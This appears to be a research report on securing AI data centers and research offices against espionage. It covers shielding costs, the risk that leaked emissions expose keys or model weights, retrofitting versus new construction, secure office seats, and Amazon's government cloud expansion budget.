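At the temperature rise and flow speed assumed for Abilene, one pipe about 71 centimeters wide could carry all the hall's water in, and another could carry it out. If the developer shields each rack instead of the whole hall, every rack needs two pipes about 39 millimeters wide, which makes 680 smaller openings to treat. An air-filled tube of either width is too wide to block a 10-gigahertz signal.

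Radio waves are eight or nine times shorter in water than in air, so a pipe full of cooling water lets through much lower frequencies than an empty one. Water also strongly absorbs the highest frequencies, which reduces leakage. Designers can bond metal pipes to the shield around their full circumference or divide the flow among narrower tubes, but narrower tubes need more pumping. There seems to be no public test of either method at the flow rates of an AI hall.

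No maker seems to have published a price or test result for a liquid-cooled shielded cabinet that meets the NSA's specification at about 147 kilowatts, the power each rack in the hall draws. Newer racks will draw more. Cabinets for racks that still use some air cooling would need honeycomb vents as well as treated pipes. It's also unclear whether a chip supplier would honor its warranty if the customer enclosed the rack in a shielded cabinet.

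### Price and lead time

Prices for full enclosures and large power filters are also hard to find, because suppliers usually quote each project separately. The only published price is for the foil tape used at China Lake, which makes up a tiny part of the total cost.

The remaining estimate, $19 million, comes from the Corps' factor, which doesn't specify an attenuation. A 100-decibel shield with 180 large filters could cost a good deal more. Even at three times the estimate, the shield would cost less than 4% as much as the equipment.

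Delay could cost more than the shield, since each idle month costs $25 million under the five-year loss of value assumed for Abilene. Lynch and Heup give 90 to 120 days for approval of a construction security plan but put question marks in place of a duration for the TEMPEST review. That uncertainty is another reason to request the review early.

Dahms and Cartagena report that few American manufacturers make radio shielding. They strongly recommend factory-made doors because workers on site rarely match their quality. NAVFAC wants an independent tester and a shielding contractor with five years of relevant experience. Builders can't store the panels indoors until the concrete has fully cured, and the shield has to be tested before finishes cover it.

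Testing a whole hall is a big job because a gap in any seam between panels could leak. If the panels measured four feet by eight, the hall would have more than eight miles of seams.

### Could leakage reveal the weights?

How much to spend on shielding depends on what an eavesdropper could learn. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that attackers can measure emissions to infer secrets such as encryption keys. It says today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended. Independent researchers can't easily check this because the chip designs are secret.

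The best reason to think that leakage threatens keys more than weights is that keys are far smaller. A typical strong key has 256 bits, while one terabyte of weights has eight trillion. An eavesdropper who could recover 1,000 useful bits per second would need about a quarter of a second for the key and about 250 years for the weights. At a million bits per second, the weights would take three months. IAPS makes the related point that the size of model weights makes them harder to take out secretly. Details such as a model's structure or training method are much smaller than the weights and could also be valuable.

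An eavesdropper might still recover the weights, because a hall may run the same model for months and give them many chances. Nobody seems to have published a useful leakage rate for a modern AI rack, let alone for 340 running at once, so the hall's size isn't enough to rule this out. Thiergart and colleagues cautiously require shielded racks for the most sensitive weights, but they don't estimate how much an unshielded rack would leak.

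If only keys are at risk, a developer might put the few machines that create and store them in a small shielded room and rely on distance and red/black separation for the rest. This is far cheaper, but it doesn't fit designs such as the architecture that Thiergart and colleagues propose, where data stays encrypted until it is inside an AI chip, so every chip needs keys. Changing the keys often would help because an old key can't unlock new data, but an old key could still unlock encrypted files that a spy had already copied.

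If the weights are at risk, shielding the whole hall is easy to justify. A model can stay valuable for months or years, and the developer can't make a stolen copy useless by changing a key.

Shielding the hall would also protect against deliberate transmission. A planted transmitter or compromised component can send data much faster than accidental leakage does. At 100 million bits per second, an ordinary speed for a wireless network, one terabyte would take about 22 hours. A shield around the hall would block a transmitter hidden anywhere inside, while shielded racks would not block one in the ceiling. The embassy in Moscow shows that intelligence services do plant transmitters in buildings, so this may be the strongest argument for spending the $19 million.

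A developer that remains unsure could have a laboratory measure the signals leaking from one rack at full load before ordering the shield. The rack would cost about $4.4 million and could go into service afterward. But without access to classified research, the laboratory might not know how much a top intelligence service could learn from those signals.

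## Converting data centers that already exist

A developer that suddenly needs much better security will already own or rent data centers full of chips, but it may not be able to convert them. The best-known argument against converting them comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) concluded from more than 100 interviews that owners probably can't retrofit existing data centers to Security Level 5 (SL5). One AI security expert told them that SL5 would almost certainly need new facilities, and several others agreed. Harris and Harris also knew of several teams studying the question, who had reached the preliminary conclusion that retrofitting couldn't be done. Edouard Harris warned in an interview with TIME that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter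 Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*).

This evidence is hard to check. Harris and Harris don't name the teams or describe the buildings they studied, and parts of the technical discussion are blacked out. Elsewhere they are less absolute. They want the government to fund prototype retrofits, and they concede that key sites will have to be retrofitted urgently if the need for security becomes clear late. Some weaknesses are easy to fix in a finished building. Former special forces operators who visited a working data center with Harris and Harris found a way to disable a $2 billion site for at least six months on a budget of $20,000 to $30,000. Fixing that weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

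The harder problems are shielding, distance, and components that an adversary may have tampered with before installation. Harris and Harris say designers must plan shielding and distance from the start. They say less about uncleared workers, but they want cleared contractors, or people vetted just as well, to staff the sites.

### Shielding and distance

Harris and Harris want air ducts kept a minimum distance from sensitive equipment, and servers kept away from the building's inner and outer walls. They think this requires a completely redesigned campus.

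An owner could create much of that distance inside a large hall by giving up floor space. The real distances are classified, but if servers had to stay ten feet from every wall, a square hall of 50,000 square feet, like the one in the shielding example, would lose about 17% of its floor. Its 340 racks stand on only about 1,800 square feet, so they would probably still fit, although the aisles, pipes and cables would need a new layout.

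The owner could build a shielded room inside the hall. The shield has to run under the racks as well as around them, so the hall must be emptied first, and the builders have to deal with every column and pipe. If only a few racks hold the most sensitive data, shielded cabinets would be much less disruptive.

Cooling could rule out a conversion. A hall that cools its racks with outside air, as Amazon does at New Carlisle, would need more shielded vents than its walls could hold. Its owner would have to install liquid cooling and probably replace the racks too. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *COPT Potranco Romp04 Liquid Cooling* (2026) registers a $6 million project to add liquid cooling to 8,000 square feet of an existing data center in San Antonio. At the same price per square foot, the building work for a 50,000-square-foot hall would cost about $38 million, though the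 registration doesn't give the cooling capacity.

The distance between the building and the nearest public road is even harder to change. The owner can sometimes buy neighboring land, but in a business park there may be none to buy.

Harris and Harris also suspect that foreign intelligence services can learn more from leaked signals than published research suggests, and can perhaps recover model weights directly under some conditions. They watched a live demonstration in which an attacker worked out the architecture of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption. Recovering the weights of a frontier model would be far harder. If they are right, both new and converted secure halls need better shielding and power filters.

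The draft SL5 standard is more cautious about retrofits. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to design in protection against leaking signals "to the maximum extent practicable", and they warn that capabilities with long lead times can't be retrofitted on short notice. They also allow secured and ordinary zones in the same facility, so a developer might not have to convert a whole building.

### Parts and workers that nobody checked

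The concern about components applies almost as much to new buildings, because their developers can't control the whole supply chain either. One Taiwanese company makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep running when it is switched off. Harris and Harris heard from operators that some other data center parts have no supplier outside China, and from a former intelligence official that the only guaranteed defense was to control the supply chain from the mine to the finished installation.

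An advantage of a new project is that inspectors can examine each part before installation. A conversion can recover some of this advantage because owners regularly replace chips, network equipment and pumps anyway. An owner could install a complete set of inspected equipment during the conversion and move the old set to an ordinary hall.

Anything inside the concrete of an existing building is hard to inspect or replace, as the Americans found with their embassy in Moscow. They needed to hold secret conversations inside the embassy, whereas in a data hall a metal box can shield the racks from the old building. A transmitter in the floor slab would then be outside the shield and pick up much less. It could still tap a power cable that ran past it, so the owner would want to lay new cables and pipes where they approach the hall.

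An owner can't realistically vet the thousands of people who have already worked on a large site. But that wouldn't disqualify a building from becoming an ordinary SCIF, because American rules don't require clearances for general construction. Contractors regularly turn offices in existing commercial buildings into SCIFs.

SL5 is meant to stop a more determined attacker, so an owner would have to take the site's history more seriously. Harris and Harris told TIME that attackers had stolen intellectual property from an American company's AI data center, but gave no details. A busy commercial site may already be compromised. Specialists can search it for hidden devices, but finding none doesn't prove the site is free of them.

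Armag's *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center* raises similar objections to converting modular data centers, which are built in factories. The company warns that builders often have to remove the walls entirely, that the computers must be offline during the work, and that accreditation isn't guaranteed even then. Armag benefits if conversion looks bad, because it sells purpose-built secure units, but its claim about the walls is plausible, since removing a wall is often the only way to find out what is inside it.

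### What government agencies do with existing buildings

The U.S. Department of Energy plans to enclose an open storage building at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, and add the security features needed to store classified items, according to its *Building 263-241F Classified Storage Conversion* (2026).

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Interim Classified Data Center Project* (2025), an environmental filing from September, calls for one or more new standalone facilities for server racks because the department's two existing data centers don't have enough electricity, cooling or space for the growth it expects. The filing's summary doesn't name the site, although the building numbers resemble those at Savannah River. Harris and Harris also recommend building new, but the department's reason is capacity, and the summary doesn't mention shielding, buried devices or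 uncleared workers.

At Fort Meade, the NSA is reconfiguring old buildings and renting others, but it told Congress that suitable locations are scarce and that the available buildings have too little power, cooling and protection against attack.

In San Antonio, the agency leased a much larger building, a former Sony chip plant, for a data center after it had used all the electricity its utility could supply at Fort Meade, according to Data Center Knowledge. The plant had 470,000 square feet of offices and research space, almost as much as one Abilene building, and is probably part of the campus the NSA now wants to buy. The cost of the conversion isn't public, and the computers presumably drew far less power than AI racks do. Still, the project suggests that a large floor area doesn't by itself prevent a conversion.

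Stolley and colleagues warn that retrofitting an existing SCIF may cost more than rebuilding it, and that the occupants have to move out during the work. They were writing about wholesale shielding, which they believed ICD 705 now required. Most upgrades don't need that much shielding, but a data hall at SL5 would.

The computers themselves can be moved to classified work fairly quickly. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico opened its Venado supercomputer in April 2024 and used it for unclassified science for about a year. In January 2025, the laboratory announced that it would move Venado to a classified network, and by late August the machine was running OpenAI's o3 model there (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The process took about seven months from the announcement, close to the six-month switch that the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to make. However, Los Alamos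 had planned the move from the beginning, according to its *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). The laboratory also designs nuclear weapons, so the site was well guarded long before the computer arrived. A commercial data center would start without that planning or security.

### Four ways to secure 50 megawatts

After consulting 21 experts, IAPS concluded that building in security from the start is simpler, more cost-effective and "sometimes necessary". This claim is weaker than Gladstone's and fits the public evidence better. The savings depend largely on what happens to the computers during a conversion.

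Suppose a developer wants 50 megawatts of secure computing. It could convert an entire 240,000-square-foot building, secure only the 50,000-square-foot hall inside it, put up a new building on a site that already has power, or start a new campus. The comparison uses these inputs:

- **Ordinary construction.** CASC (2024), an association of academic computing centers, gives $7 million to $12 million per megawatt for a new 10-megawatt data center. Abilene's $9 million is within that range.
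- **Ordinary retrofits.** GIXtools' *Moving AI workloads off the cloud?*, a repost of a trade article and a weak source, gives $4 million to $8 million per megawatt.
- **Security features.** The Corps' construction factors, with shielding, give about $172 million for the building or $40 million for the hall alone. These figures leave out guards and surveillance technicians.
- **Power for a new campus.** The financial model of Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, implies about $84 million for 50 megawatts of on-site gas turbines.
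- **Lost computing.** The equipment in the hall loses $25 million of its value each month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of new chips earn nearly $200 million a month, or about $100 million for this hall.

The conversion times come from two project registrations in San Antonio. The liquid cooling project is due to take 12 months, and the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *COPT Potranco* (2026) allows about 22 months to fit out an empty 141,081-square-foot shell as a data center. Neither registration mentions security work, and an AI company in a hurry might finish sooner. For new construction, the table uses Abilene's 16 months and the 24 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a typical American project. It then adds up to eight months for security, as before.

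| | Convert the whole building | Secure one hall | New building, existing power | New campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | $370–570 million | $40–240 million | $520–770 million | $610–860 million |
| Construction time | 22 months | 12 months | 16–24 months | 24–32 months |
| Computing time lost | 22 months | 12 months | None, if there is spare power | None |
| Value of lost computing | $550 million–$2.2 billion | $300 million–$1.2 billion | None | None |
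| Main remaining risk | Devices in the old structure | The same, plus ordinary neighbors and shared utilities | Neighbors and shared utilities | Compromised components |

The low estimate for securing one hall applies if its power and cooling equipment can stay. The high estimate adds retrofit work at $4 million per megawatt. All four options also need several months of design and review, but an existing hall can keep running during that time. Government accreditation would take even longer.

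Converting the whole building saves $150 million to $200 million in construction costs compared with building a new one. If the chips sit idle, the value of the lost computing cancels that saving within six to eight months at the lower estimate and within two months at the higher one. Conversion also takes about as long as constructing a new building, so it makes little sense for a developer that can build elsewhere.

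Securing one hall is more attractive, especially between two generations of chips, when the developer can remove the old racks, let the builders work in an empty hall, and delay buying the new racks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt site about $550 million over its life, which would be about $275 million for this hall. With construction, the total is $315 million to $515 million, which is $205 million to $255 million less than a new building. A hall still under construction would be even better, because the builders wouldn't have to remove anything.

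The secured hall would still sit beside ordinary ones. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that in a shared data center, an attacker can walk in and plant a spying device nearby or alter the hardware. A developer that owns the whole campus has no other tenants, but technicians in the ordinary halls could still get close to the secure one, and they might also sabotage a cooling plant that serves both. Harris and Harris point out that sabotage can lead to theft, because a developer whose secure site is out of action may move its work to a less secure one.

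A new building avoids most of these compromises, but only if power is available. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that large transformers in North America take more than two years on average to arrive, and that on-site generators typically take one to two years to procure. If a campus has no spare power, the developer could finish the new building, install its racks and then shut down an old hall to free the electricity, losing weeks of computing instead of a year.

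Some government sites might offer both power and guards. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compares 17 Energy Department sites with two private data centers and three retired plants. Two nuclear weapons sites, Pantex in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus, ranked near the top along with Stargate. Savannah River has guarded land but would need new generators. The government is negotiating a lease there for a 1,000-megawatt data center that would have about 2,000 megawatts of its own generation, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA picks Amentum to potentially develop Savannah River data center*.

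### How much of Gladstone's claim survives

Harris and Harris are probably right about data centers that use outside air for cooling, are close to public roads or have no room for a shield. They are also right that a developer can't count on a quick conversion in an emergency. Emptying a large hall, shielding it and filling it with inspected equipment would probably take most of a year even with unlimited money, and the developer would lose the use of its chips when it most needed them.

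Harris and Harris's broader claim that existing data centers can't reach the highest level of security is unproven. No public evidence shows whether a shielded, liquid-cooled hall inside an ordinary building could withstand a top intelligence service. The classified research they allude to could confirm their claim.

The case for new buildings is better supported. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers can already use proven technologies to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. The design depends on limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so it wouldn't suit researchers who change their code every day. A developer constructing a new facility for training and research would still have to solve many of the problems that make conversion difficult.

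## A secure office for AI researchers

A secure site for AI research needs a secure office where researchers can use the protected computers, because a spy who can read their screens or plug into their network may not need to enter the data hall. The office uses little power and holds no expensive racks, but it has to fit many more people than the hall, and researchers may want it in a city center.

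### How many people need a secured seat

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on model weights, expects the strictest rules to affect only small groups, because most work at an AI company doesn't require direct access to the full weights of its best model. He told AI Frontiers in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that putting a whole organization in a SCIF is "very, very far from what's actually being suggested".

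The draft SL5 standard implies a larger number of secured seats. Thiergart and colleagues say direct access to weights is needed for tasks such as training, running and fine-tuning a model, and studying its internal computations. Researchers can't write code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, so they would do much of their work on the wider protected network. Their terminals belong in a Red Zone, even in a San Francisco office, so a researcher who never accesses the weights could still need a secured seat.

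The disagreement is mostly about what needs protection. Nevo was talking about weights, while the draft also covers research secrets, which a large share of the technical staff know. A company that wanted to protect only weights and keys could perhaps leave most of its research on an ordinary network and secure a few dozen seats.

Vetting also limits how many people can work in the office. The draft's escort rule applies even to people at the second-highest vetting level. At the earlier ratio of one escort for every five installers, an office with 50 fully vetted people and 250 others would need all 50 to work as escorts. To avoid this, the company would have to give nearly everyone with a regular seat the highest level of vetting.

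No AI company seems to have published its own count, so the example below uses 50, 300 and 1,000 seats. For scale, Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026, according to Mentat's short news digest *The first frontier lab files*.

### Cost per seat

The table assumes 150 square feet per seat, including a share of the meeting rooms, corridors and entrance. It uses Plante Moran's prices of about $500 per square foot for larger SCIFs and $1,000 for smaller or more complex ones.

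| Seats | Share of 5,000 employees | Floor area | Cost at $500 per sq ft | Cost at $1,000 per sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 7,500 sq ft | $3.75 million | $7.5 million |
| 300 | 6% | 45,000 sq ft | $22.5 million | $45 million |
| 1,000 | 20% | 150,000 sq ft | $75 million | $150 million |

Each seat therefore costs $75,000 to $150,000, excluding rent, furniture, computers and guards. The 50-seat office would probably be near the top of that range or above it, and the 1,000-seat office near the bottom. Very small offices save less than these per-seat costs suggest. Roeder (2026), in *What are SCIFs and why is construction booming in Northern Virginia?*, mentions minimums of $1.5 million, which would pay for ten seats at $150,000 each.

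The cost of a seat depends as much on its floor area as on the price per square foot. Cyber Command's planned building at Fort Meade would have about 310 square feet per person, although that includes space for other purposes. At that density, a seat would cost $155,000 to $310,000.

Guards also cost far more per seat in a small office. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five people, or $1.2 million a year at the earlier figure of $250,000 each. That is $24,000 per seat per year in a 50-seat office and $1,200 in a 1,000-seat office. Over five years, guarding the 50-seat office would cost almost as much as building it.

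### Four kinds of office

A company could fit out leased floors, buy modular units, rent desks in a shared commercial SCIF, or put up a new building beside the data center.

| | Leased floors | Modular units | Shared SCIF | New building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per seat | $75,000–150,000, plus rent | No public price found | $500 to a few thousand dollars a month | $160,000–210,000 |
| Time if the company approves the office itself | 9–15 months | Depends on the factory's backlog | Not applicable | About 19 months |
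| Time with government accreditation | 12–39 months | Depends on the sponsor | Short, if the company and its staff already have clearances | 22–43 months |
| Control over neighbors | Only on the floors it rents | Good in a fenced yard | Almost none | Good |

The price of the new building is based on the total project cost of the NSA's recent offices at Fort Meade, in 2026 dollars, and the same 150 square feet per seat. The schedules allow six to 12 months of construction for leased floors and 16 months for the new building, the time Abilene took. The company's own reviews add three months, and the government times come from the earlier timelines. The slow end of those timelines may be realistic, because Plante Moran estimates that accreditation takes six to 18 months, not counting planning or construction.

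#### Modular units

Nooks, a company that rents out classified workspace, also supplies mobile SCIFs. According to a Bloomberg story republished on Pocket, they range in size from a phone booth to a full-size shipping container and travel on flatbed trailers. Nooks says it can set one up anywhere in the United States within eight hours, according to Forisha (2025), *EP 68*, a summary of a podcast interview with the company's chief executive. The eight-hour figure presumably applies to a unit the company has already built.

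Containers work better for a small team than for a research department. A 40-foot container has about 320 square feet of floor, enough for two people at the assumed density or about six if they sit close together. Even with six in each, 300 researchers would need 50 containers. The Pentagon plans to produce about 50 mobile SCIFs for the whole country under its Secure Space Network program (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies*).

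That program is for companies that want defense work, and they must still complete the earlier steps. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a company still needs its own facility clearance to work on a classified contract. A private developer could buy similar units and put them inside the fence of its data center as temporary offices during construction.

#### Shared SCIFs

Renting is much cheaper at first. Nooks quoted $500 per user per month in 2025, while the Bloomberg story reported prices from a few hundred dollars for an hour or two to a few thousand a month for full-time use. The $500 rate probably buys only occasional access. If a full-time desk costs $3,000 a month, the total rent would equal the cost of fitting out a leased seat after two to four years.

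Space is limited, though. In 2024 Nooks had about 150 individual workspaces at three sites, and its site near the Pentagon could handle only Secret material. The Gazette's *Nooks opens in Colorado Springs* describes a 60,000-square-foot site there and lists the others as Washington and El Segundo, near Los Angeles. The network may soon grow, since Nooks (2026) announced a nationwide expansion under a four-year contract with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology.

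Nooks argues that a professionally run facility is safer than thousands of companies each interpreting the security rules for themselves. This is plausible for small contractors, which may have no full-time security staff, but less so for a company with the world's most capable models. The operator would control the doors and alarms, and employees of other companies would work nearby. Users also need government clearances, which many AI researchers don't have.

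A shared SCIF makes more sense for a few cleared employees who need to read threat reports or work on a government contract. Syntasa, a small AI company, rents secure space from Westway, a Nooks competitor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* proposes a Pentagon pilot program to give small companies and universities access to such space. H.R. 6326 would have the Pentagon plan for wider use of shared facilities.

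#### A building beside the data center

A new building costs the most per seat, but the company controls the surrounding land and can build it at the same time as the data halls. Oak Ridge has a similar plan to attach a wing for researchers to its data center.

The connection to the computers is also easier to protect from an office on the campus, which needs only a guarded cable. For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that one compromised product doesn't expose the traffic. But they list as an open question whether any long-distance link can withstand a top intelligence service. If none can, researchers in a distant city office couldn't safely use the protected network, however secure the office itself was.

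### A secured floor in a city tower

AI companies already rent a lot of space in ordinary towers, which is convenient but hard to secure. OpenAI's hardware venture with the designer Jony Ive recently leased 115,000 square feet in a 21-story building in San Francisco (Maxwell, 2026, *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture*). At the assumed density, that space would fit about 770 secured seats.

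A tenant needs the landlord's consent before building a secure office. Stolley and colleagues advise tenants to check what their lease says about alterations, how long consent takes, and how many years remain on the lease. A landlord may require the tenant to remove the shielding and restore the space when the lease ends. The standard federal lease waives that duty for government agencies, but a private company would have to negotiate its own waiver. A short lease raises the yearly cost, since a seat that costs $150,000 works out at $30,000 a year over five years and $15,000 over ten. Some landlords may welcome the work, because accredited space can attract other government contractors later.

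Neighbors are harder to deal with, because a tenant on the next floor could put a receiver about four meters from the nearest computer. In open air, the signal there would be 25 times as strong (14 decibels higher) as at 20 meters, although the concrete floor would absorb some of it. The company could rent the floors above and below for its ordinary staff, which costs little extra if it needs the space anyway. But a 50-seat office that takes up only part of a floor may have other tenants on every side.

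Glass walls create another problem. Roeder's summary of the federal rules (no windows, no phones and no ground-floor access) is stricter than the published specifications. Nooks puts anti-eavesdropping filters on the windows at its Pentagon site. To meet the draft SL5 standard, a company would probably have to build a windowless room inside the glass. If the room stood ten feet back from the glass on every side of a square 20,000-square-foot floor, about a quarter of the area would fall outside it. An office for 300 people would then need just over three floors instead of two and a quarter. Ordinary staff could sit in the outer strip.

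Everyone has to leave their phone outside, so the office needs lockers before the entrance and someone to watch the door. The draft's interlocking doors could also cause queues. If each person takes 15 seconds to pass through, one vestibule admits 240 people an hour, so 1,000 people arriving within the same hour would need five vestibules.

Guards in the lobby may not be close enough to meet the five-minute response limit for open storage. If the elevators are out of service, a guard who takes 20 seconds per floor can climb only 15 floors in that time. The company could station guards on or near the secured floors. It could also try to qualify for closed storage, which allows 15 minutes, by using terminals that store nothing and locking all disks, keys and papers in approved safes at night.

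Cables between the secured floors and the street usually run through shafts that the landlord controls and that other tenants' technicians may enter. If the cables carry traffic from a Weight Enclave, the landlord would also have to allow the alarmed conduit that the draft requires.

Many of the builders who know how to do this work are across the country from San Francisco. According to figures Roeder cites from the property firm JLL, SCIF projects in Virginia and Maryland grew from 298,000 square feet in 2021 to 1.58 million in 2025. A 1,000-seat office would equal almost a tenth of the 2025 figure.

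### What AI companies have disclosed

AI companies have tightened access to their offices, but the measures reported publicly fall well short of a SCIF. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had installed fingerprint scanners, moved some of its technology to offline computers, and restricted which employees could discuss sensitive projects in shared spaces. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed people close to the company, who also described stricter vetting.

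By November 2026, OpenAI was using turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and it kept private and public meeting rooms in separate areas. Meta's Superintelligence Lab had a building in Menlo Park, California, that other staff couldn't enter, and even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit. Anthropic described its vetting, access controls and monitoring of insiders, but gave no details of its rooms. These accounts come from *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes another Financial Times report.

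Meta's arrangement is the closest to a purpose-built secure office, because a separate building has no neighbors on the next floor. None of the accounts mentions radio shielding, soundproofing or government accreditation. Constantin also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. Shielding can block a hidden transmitter, but it can't stop an employee from carrying a recorder in and out, so a secure office also needs searches at the door.

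OpenAI has some staff with government clearances. It said of its Pentagon contract that "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop", according to Fortune (2026). If they handle classified material, they must do so in approved space, which could belong to OpenAI, the government or another contractor. OpenAI didn't specify which in that statement.

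## Amazon's 1.3-gigawatt government expansion, and security's share of the bill

A secure office for researchers costs tens of millions of dollars, while a gigawatt of AI computing costs tens of billions. Amazon's plan to expand its cloud for US government customers is probably the largest secure AI project any company has announced, so it is the obvious case for estimating how much security adds to the cost at that scale.

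### What Amazon has announced and built

On November 24, 2025, Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the government customers of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The investment would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity to AWS's Top Secret, Secret, and GovCloud regions (groups of data centers). GovCloud handles sensitive but unclassified work. Construction was to start in 2026. Amazon gave no locations or detailed schedule, according to MeriTalk. The research firm Forrester describes the plan as a ten-year investment.

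AWS opened GovCloud in 2011, its first Top Secret region in 2014 and its first Secret region in 2017, and has since added a second region of each kind. It therefore already has the sponsors and accredited buildings that most AI developers lack.

As of early December 2026, Amazon doesn't seem to have announced a groundbreaking or named a site. In June, Amazon mentioned the $50 billion expansion in an account of its Washington conference but reported no construction. A newsletter from AWS (2026) that month reported that Nvidia's B200 chips had become available in the existing GovCloud region in the eastern United States, so AWS can evidently add government capacity by putting new chips into buildings it already has. Outsiders can't tell whether such upgrades count toward the 1.3 gigawatts.

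The most concrete news came on August 26 (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*), when Amazon and Nvidia said they planned to install 100,000 AI chips for government work at Impact Level 6 and above. Level 6 is the Defense Department's cloud category for Secret information. At 72 chips per rack, the chips would fill about 1,400 racks. These would draw 200 to 300 megawatts, depending on the chip generation, which is roughly a fifth of the planned 1.3 gigawatts. The companies gave no site, budget or completion date for the chips, and didn't say whether they are part of the $50 billion plan.

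Amazon can probably afford the government expansion. *AWS Pours $6B Into New US Data Center* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on capital investment in 2026. Spread over ten years, the expansion would cost Amazon $5 billion a year, about 2% of its planned capital investment for 2026.

### Amazon's price per gigawatt

Dividing $50 billion by 1.3 gigawatts gives about $38.5 billion per gigawatt. We can't estimate the cost of security by comparing this figure with the cost of ordinary AI data centers, because commercial estimates vary too much.

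Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated $35 billion in the same month, while Nvidia had cited $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably anticipating more expensive chips.

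Bernstein raised its figure to $47.3 billion in June 2026, for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks, as 卜 reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. In October it gave a range of $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, with OpenAI's own chip at the bottom and Vera Rubin at the top, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, also gave $47 billion, but his figure probably has the same origin as Bernstein's June figure. The details Mujtaba reported in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, including 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, are the same as Bernstein's.

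| Commercial estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Amazon's $38.5 billion is |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, facility power, November 2025 | about $30 billion | $8.5 billion higher |
| Bernstein, November 2025 | $35 billion | $3.5 billion higher |
| Bernstein, various chips, October 2026 | $34.6–39.5 billion | between $3.9 billion higher and $1 billion lower |
| Epoch AI, server power, November 2025 | $44 billion | $5.5 billion lower |
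| Bernstein, Vera Rubin, June 2026 | $47.3 billion | $8.8 billion lower |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $50–60 billion | $11.5–21.5 billion lower |

Depending on the row, security appears to cost Amazon $8.5 billion per gigawatt or save it more than $20 billion. These differences reflect factors other than security. Amazon didn't say whether its 1.3 gigawatts is server power or facility power, and that distinction alone changes the result by $14 billion. It also plans to use both Nvidia's chips and its own Trainium chips, but the mix is unknown. "Up to $50 billion" is a ceiling, and "nearly 1.3 gigawatts" is rounded.

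The chips may also need replacing before the ten-year period ends. At the prices in the budget below, building 1.3 gigawatts of capacity and fitting it with two generations of chips would cost about $82 billion, so the plan is very unlikely to include a full replacement.

Some of the capacity will also be in GovCloud, which doesn't need SCIFs. The government regions differ from ordinary ones in more than construction. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) lists data handling, isolation from commercial projects and the nationality of employees. Isolation probably means running a second copy of many cloud services, an expense a developer with one private cluster wouldn't have.

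### A budget for one gigawatt

Amazon's total doesn't reveal the security premium, so the alternative is to price an ordinary cluster with one gigawatt of facility power and add the cost of security separately. In Bernstein's June estimate, the racks use 78% of that power, or about 780 megawatts, which is enough for 3,557 Vera Rubin racks at 220 kilowatts each.

In June, Bernstein estimated that each rack cost $9.1 million, including $3.96 million for 72 AI chips ($55,000 each), about $3.2 million for memory and storage, and $1.27 million for networking. By October it had cut its estimate to $7.52 million, mainly because it changed its assumptions about memory and storage. At the new price, 3,557 racks cost $26.7 billion, which leaves about $13 billion of Bernstein's $39.5 billion for everything else. Subtracting the same $13 billion from a $38 billion budget like Amazon's leaves $25 billion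 for racks.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | $13.8 billion | Bernstein's proportions |
| Memory and storage | $5.4 billion | Bernstein's proportions, with the whole October cut applied here |
| Networks | $4.2 billion | Bernstein's proportions |
| Other rack parts, including their own power and cooling | $1.6 billion | Remainder of the $25 billion |
| Power equipment | $7.0 billion | Assumed to be twice the cost of cooling |
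| Cooling plant | $3.5 billion | Assumed |
| Building and land | $2.5 billion | Abilene's registered construction cost, plus an assumed $0.3 billion for land |
| **Total before security** | **$38 billion** | |

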